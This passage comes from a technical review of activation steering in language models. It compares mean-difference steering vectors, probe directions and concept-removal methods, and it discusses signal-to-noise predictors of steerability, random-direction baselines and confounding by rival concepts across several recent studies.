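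The study also projected the embeddings onto Fisher's discriminant. Classes that overlapped along the mean difference then separated completely, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This separation is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly, because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 embeddings used to fit the discriminant. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

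### Seven prompts and seven vectors

Braun then tried to improve the vectors by changing the training prompts. Seven prompt types used different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. No type was consistently better than the others, and each left between 29% and 43% of prompts anti-steerable.

The vectors themselves were quite different across prompt types, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 for the same behaviour. Sampling error can't explain these differences, since vectors from repeated samples of at least 200 pairs of one prompt type had cosines above 0.99 with each other.

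The vectors might still share one component that changes the output, while the rest has no effect. Two vectors that are each 75 degrees from a common direction have a cosine of only 0.07 if their other components are perpendicular. Or the vectors might change the output through different mechanisms. For example, one might make the model follow an instruction, while another makes it continue a pattern set by the examples.

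Results for individual prompts suggest that the vectors work by different routes. Datasets that responded well to one type of vector usually responded well to the others, with many correlations above 0.8. But the correlations across individual prompts were much more mixed, and some were negative. If the vectors worked only through one shared component, the same prompts should have responded most strongly to all of them. Braun interprets the vectors as different linear approximations of one nonlinear representation. Whether the vectors work through a shared component or by different routes, a mean difference that steers well may not estimate a single true direction for the behaviour, because another prompt format can give a nearly perpendicular vector that works about as well.

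Further training can also rotate a direction without making the classes harder to tell apart. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared reasoning problems with factual questions in a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. A linear probe separated the problems from the questions perfectly both times, but the average cosine between the mean differences before and after training was only 0.45. The direction may partly reflect vocabulary, since a classifier that used only word frequencies was 96% accurate. Nabi did not test whether either direction affected the output.

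### Signal-to-noise ratio as a predictor

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They computed the steering vector and the geometric measures from half of each dataset and the steerability score from the other half, and repeated this at different layers.

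The best predictor of steerability was the signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the sum of the two classes' variances. This is half the ratio used earlier, which divides by the average variance. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 over all the models and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. A straight-line fit over all the models would therefore account for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Directional agreement did almost as well, but the number of dimensions the difference vectors filled was a poor predictor.

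The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers adjusted for differences between datasets, and also after they adjusted for differences between layers. The ratio therefore contains information that the choice of dataset alone does not. The evidence is somewhat weaker for ranking layers within a dataset, where the rank correlation was 0.56. Neighbouring layers also have similar embeddings, so their results are not independent.

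As in Braun's study, a longer mean difference produces a larger push. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked the two parts of the ratio separately on the personality datasets. The squared length alone had correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models, but −0.03 and 0.12 in the Llama models, where the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. Raw length is clearly not the whole explanation. But the ratio also measures the size of the push relative to the normal spread of the embeddings, and testing how much this relative size matters would require steering with vectors of equal relative length.

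The researchers also built artificial embeddings with a known true direction. Each embedding was a sum of a target feature and 20 to 120 other active features with slightly overlapping directions. Only the target's average strength differed between the two classes. They computed a mean difference from 400 pairs and measured its cosine with the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine, −0.33 with the number of active features and −0.01 with the largest overlap allowed between features. They take this as evidence that the ratio predicts steering because it tracks how well the mean difference recovers the true direction.

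Much of that 0.91 follows mathematically from sampling error. With a fixed number of examples, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, as in the earlier formula. Extra active features add variance, which lowers the ratio, while small overlaps barely change the total variance.

The artificial data also had no confounding. Confounding can raise the ratio while making the direction worse. In the earlier example of photographs with confounded backgrounds, if the noise has variance 1 in each dimension, the ratio as defined earlier is 4/5.25, or 0.76, when the backgrounds are balanced. When they are confounded, the ratio rises to 7.24/4.44, or 1.63, even though the mean difference is 42 degrees off the intended direction. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that sampling error is small, but not evidence that the vector contains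 only the intended concept.

Both studies measured the preference between two answer options, so they do not show whether the predictors work for free text or whether steered text stays fluent. Both are also correlational, so a third property, such as how consistently the model represents a behaviour, could produce both clear separation and strong steering.

### When classification, steering and removal disagree

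If one direction fully captured a concept, it should do well at classification, steering and removal. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 study, compared several directions on all three tasks in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The concept was how pleasant a described situation is, and the data were pairs of sentences, one describing a more pleasant situation than the other.

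| Direction | Classifying new pairs | Steering the tone of new text | Removing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights | Best, about 83% | Worse than most others in later layers | No visible effect |
| "Love" minus "hate" | About 78% | Works | No visible effect |
| Mean difference | Less accurate than logistic regression | Works | About as good as LEACE |

The direction that classified best was therefore among the worst for removing the concept. Removal meant that a newly trained classifier could no longer find the concept in the embeddings. The mean difference has a built-in advantage on this test, because deleting it makes the class means equal. The test does not show whether the model's output stopped depending on the concept.

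Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the disagreement between probing and steering more closely. They used a family of directions

(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the within-class covariance, δ is the mean difference and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is Fisher's discriminant, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference. In the earlier example of correlated noise, the direction moves from (1, −0.45) at λ = 0 through (1, −0.28) at λ = 2.5 towards (1, 0).

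Moving far along a direction changes more than the target concept, so a direction could appear to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences, and compared steering effects where that change was equal.

For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was always closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best probing direction steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference did.

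For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched, so a mismatch between them may have caused it.

The results fit the distinction between encoding and readout directions. This distinction explains why mean differences are a better default for steering, but not why some of them fail.

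Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, used a test that combines removal and steering. The test runs GPT-J on "but his favorite color is" and replaces the embedding's component along a proposed gender direction with the component from "but her favorite color is". If the direction contains all the gender information GPT-J uses, the prediction should change to match the "her" sentence. Directions taken from probe weights mostly failed. A direction chosen so that removing it stops linear classifiers from detecting gender did much better, even on French sentences.

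A direction can do well on the swap even if it carries other information along with gender, so Fabien also measured its effect on unrelated concepts. In a later note, he reported that removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

### Comparing concept directions with random ones

A large enough push in any direction can change a model's output, so a steering result needs a comparison with pushes of the same size in other directions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2 7B along a learned direction for correctness shifted results by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and positive settings. Steering along a random direction, or along one perpendicular to the learned direction, shifted them by less than 1 point, well within the range expected by chance.

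Random directions sometimes change a model's answers too. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying that they didn't know the answer to a trivia question. Among wrong answers that the model had given inconsistently, steering along the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction that disturbed neutral text equally raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The mean difference clearly had a larger effect, but some of the answers were so unstable that steering in any direction would change them.

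There is no good evidence that the vector helped the models retrieve facts. Models sometimes answered a question wrongly but could produce the right answer when sampled again. Steering with the mean difference corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors, while steering with the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These percentages are based on only 33 to 71 questions per model.

Researchers have also compared how models respond internally to mean-difference directions and random directions. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, they rotated a prompt's embedding in an early layer, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the embedding moved in the second-to-last layer. They computed the mean differences from sets of thirty matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin, and tested them on other prompts. The random directions came from differences between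 unrelated web texts. They are a harder baseline than random numbers because they follow the natural variation of the embeddings.

Small rotations in random directions had little effect later in the network, as if the intervening layers damped them. Rotations along mean differences caused a strong response at much smaller angles. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like the random ones, even when they were among the most active on the prompt. The same pattern appeared for male versus female text, for two programming languages, and when the team added vectors without fixing the length.

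The models are therefore unusually sensitive to these mean differences, which is evidence that later layers respond to something in them. The results are preliminary and cover only a few concepts with very distinct classes. The weak response to autoencoder directions is evidence that each direction is not, by itself, a unit of the model's computation. A concept spread over several of these directions could still affect the model's output when they change together.

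### Effects from another concept's direction

A random baseline can't rule out that a steering vector works because of something other than its intended concept. For a small push, the change in the model's preference is approximately

c (g · v),

where v is the steering vector, c is the multiplier and g is the gradient of the preference with respect to the embedding. Every vector less than 90 degrees from g has a positive effect. A successful experiment shows that v has a component along g, but not what the rest of v represents or which concept that component belongs to.

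Suppose a network's score for "bring a coat" depends only on whether the photograph was taken outdoors, so that g is (0, 1, 0). Adding the correct dog vector, (2, 0, 0), doesn't change this score, but adding the confounded one, (2, 1.8, 0), raises it by 1.8. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network associates dogs with coats. Random directions would usually change the score much less, so the usual control of comparing against them would seem to confirm the mistake.

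This objection applies to several of the results above. Tan and colleagues suggest that vectors for hard-to-steer behaviours encode incidental features of the prompts, and the effects of answer letters support this. Function vectors likewise carried the language or format of their prompts into the output. It is harder to interpret cases where different prompt types give nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects, because each vector could contain a different mixture of the behaviour and cues from its prompts.

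An experimenter can test for a suspected rival concept. In the example, balancing the backgrounds or removing the outdoors vector from the dog vector would make the effect on "bring a coat" disappear. For a language model, the experimenter could reverse the answer letters, vary the format and check outputs that should change only if the rival concept is responsible. These checks cover only rivals someone has thought of. They matter less to a developer who only wants to change a particular output, although an unintended component could still cause side effects on other prompts.

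A failed steering experiment is also ambiguous. The vector may be applied at too early or too late a layer, or a straight path may leave the curve on which the model represents the concept. The model may also already favour the target answer, leaving little room for an increase. In one of Billa's tests, the gender vector pointed correctly towards "she", but the probability rose by only about 0.01 from around 0.4.
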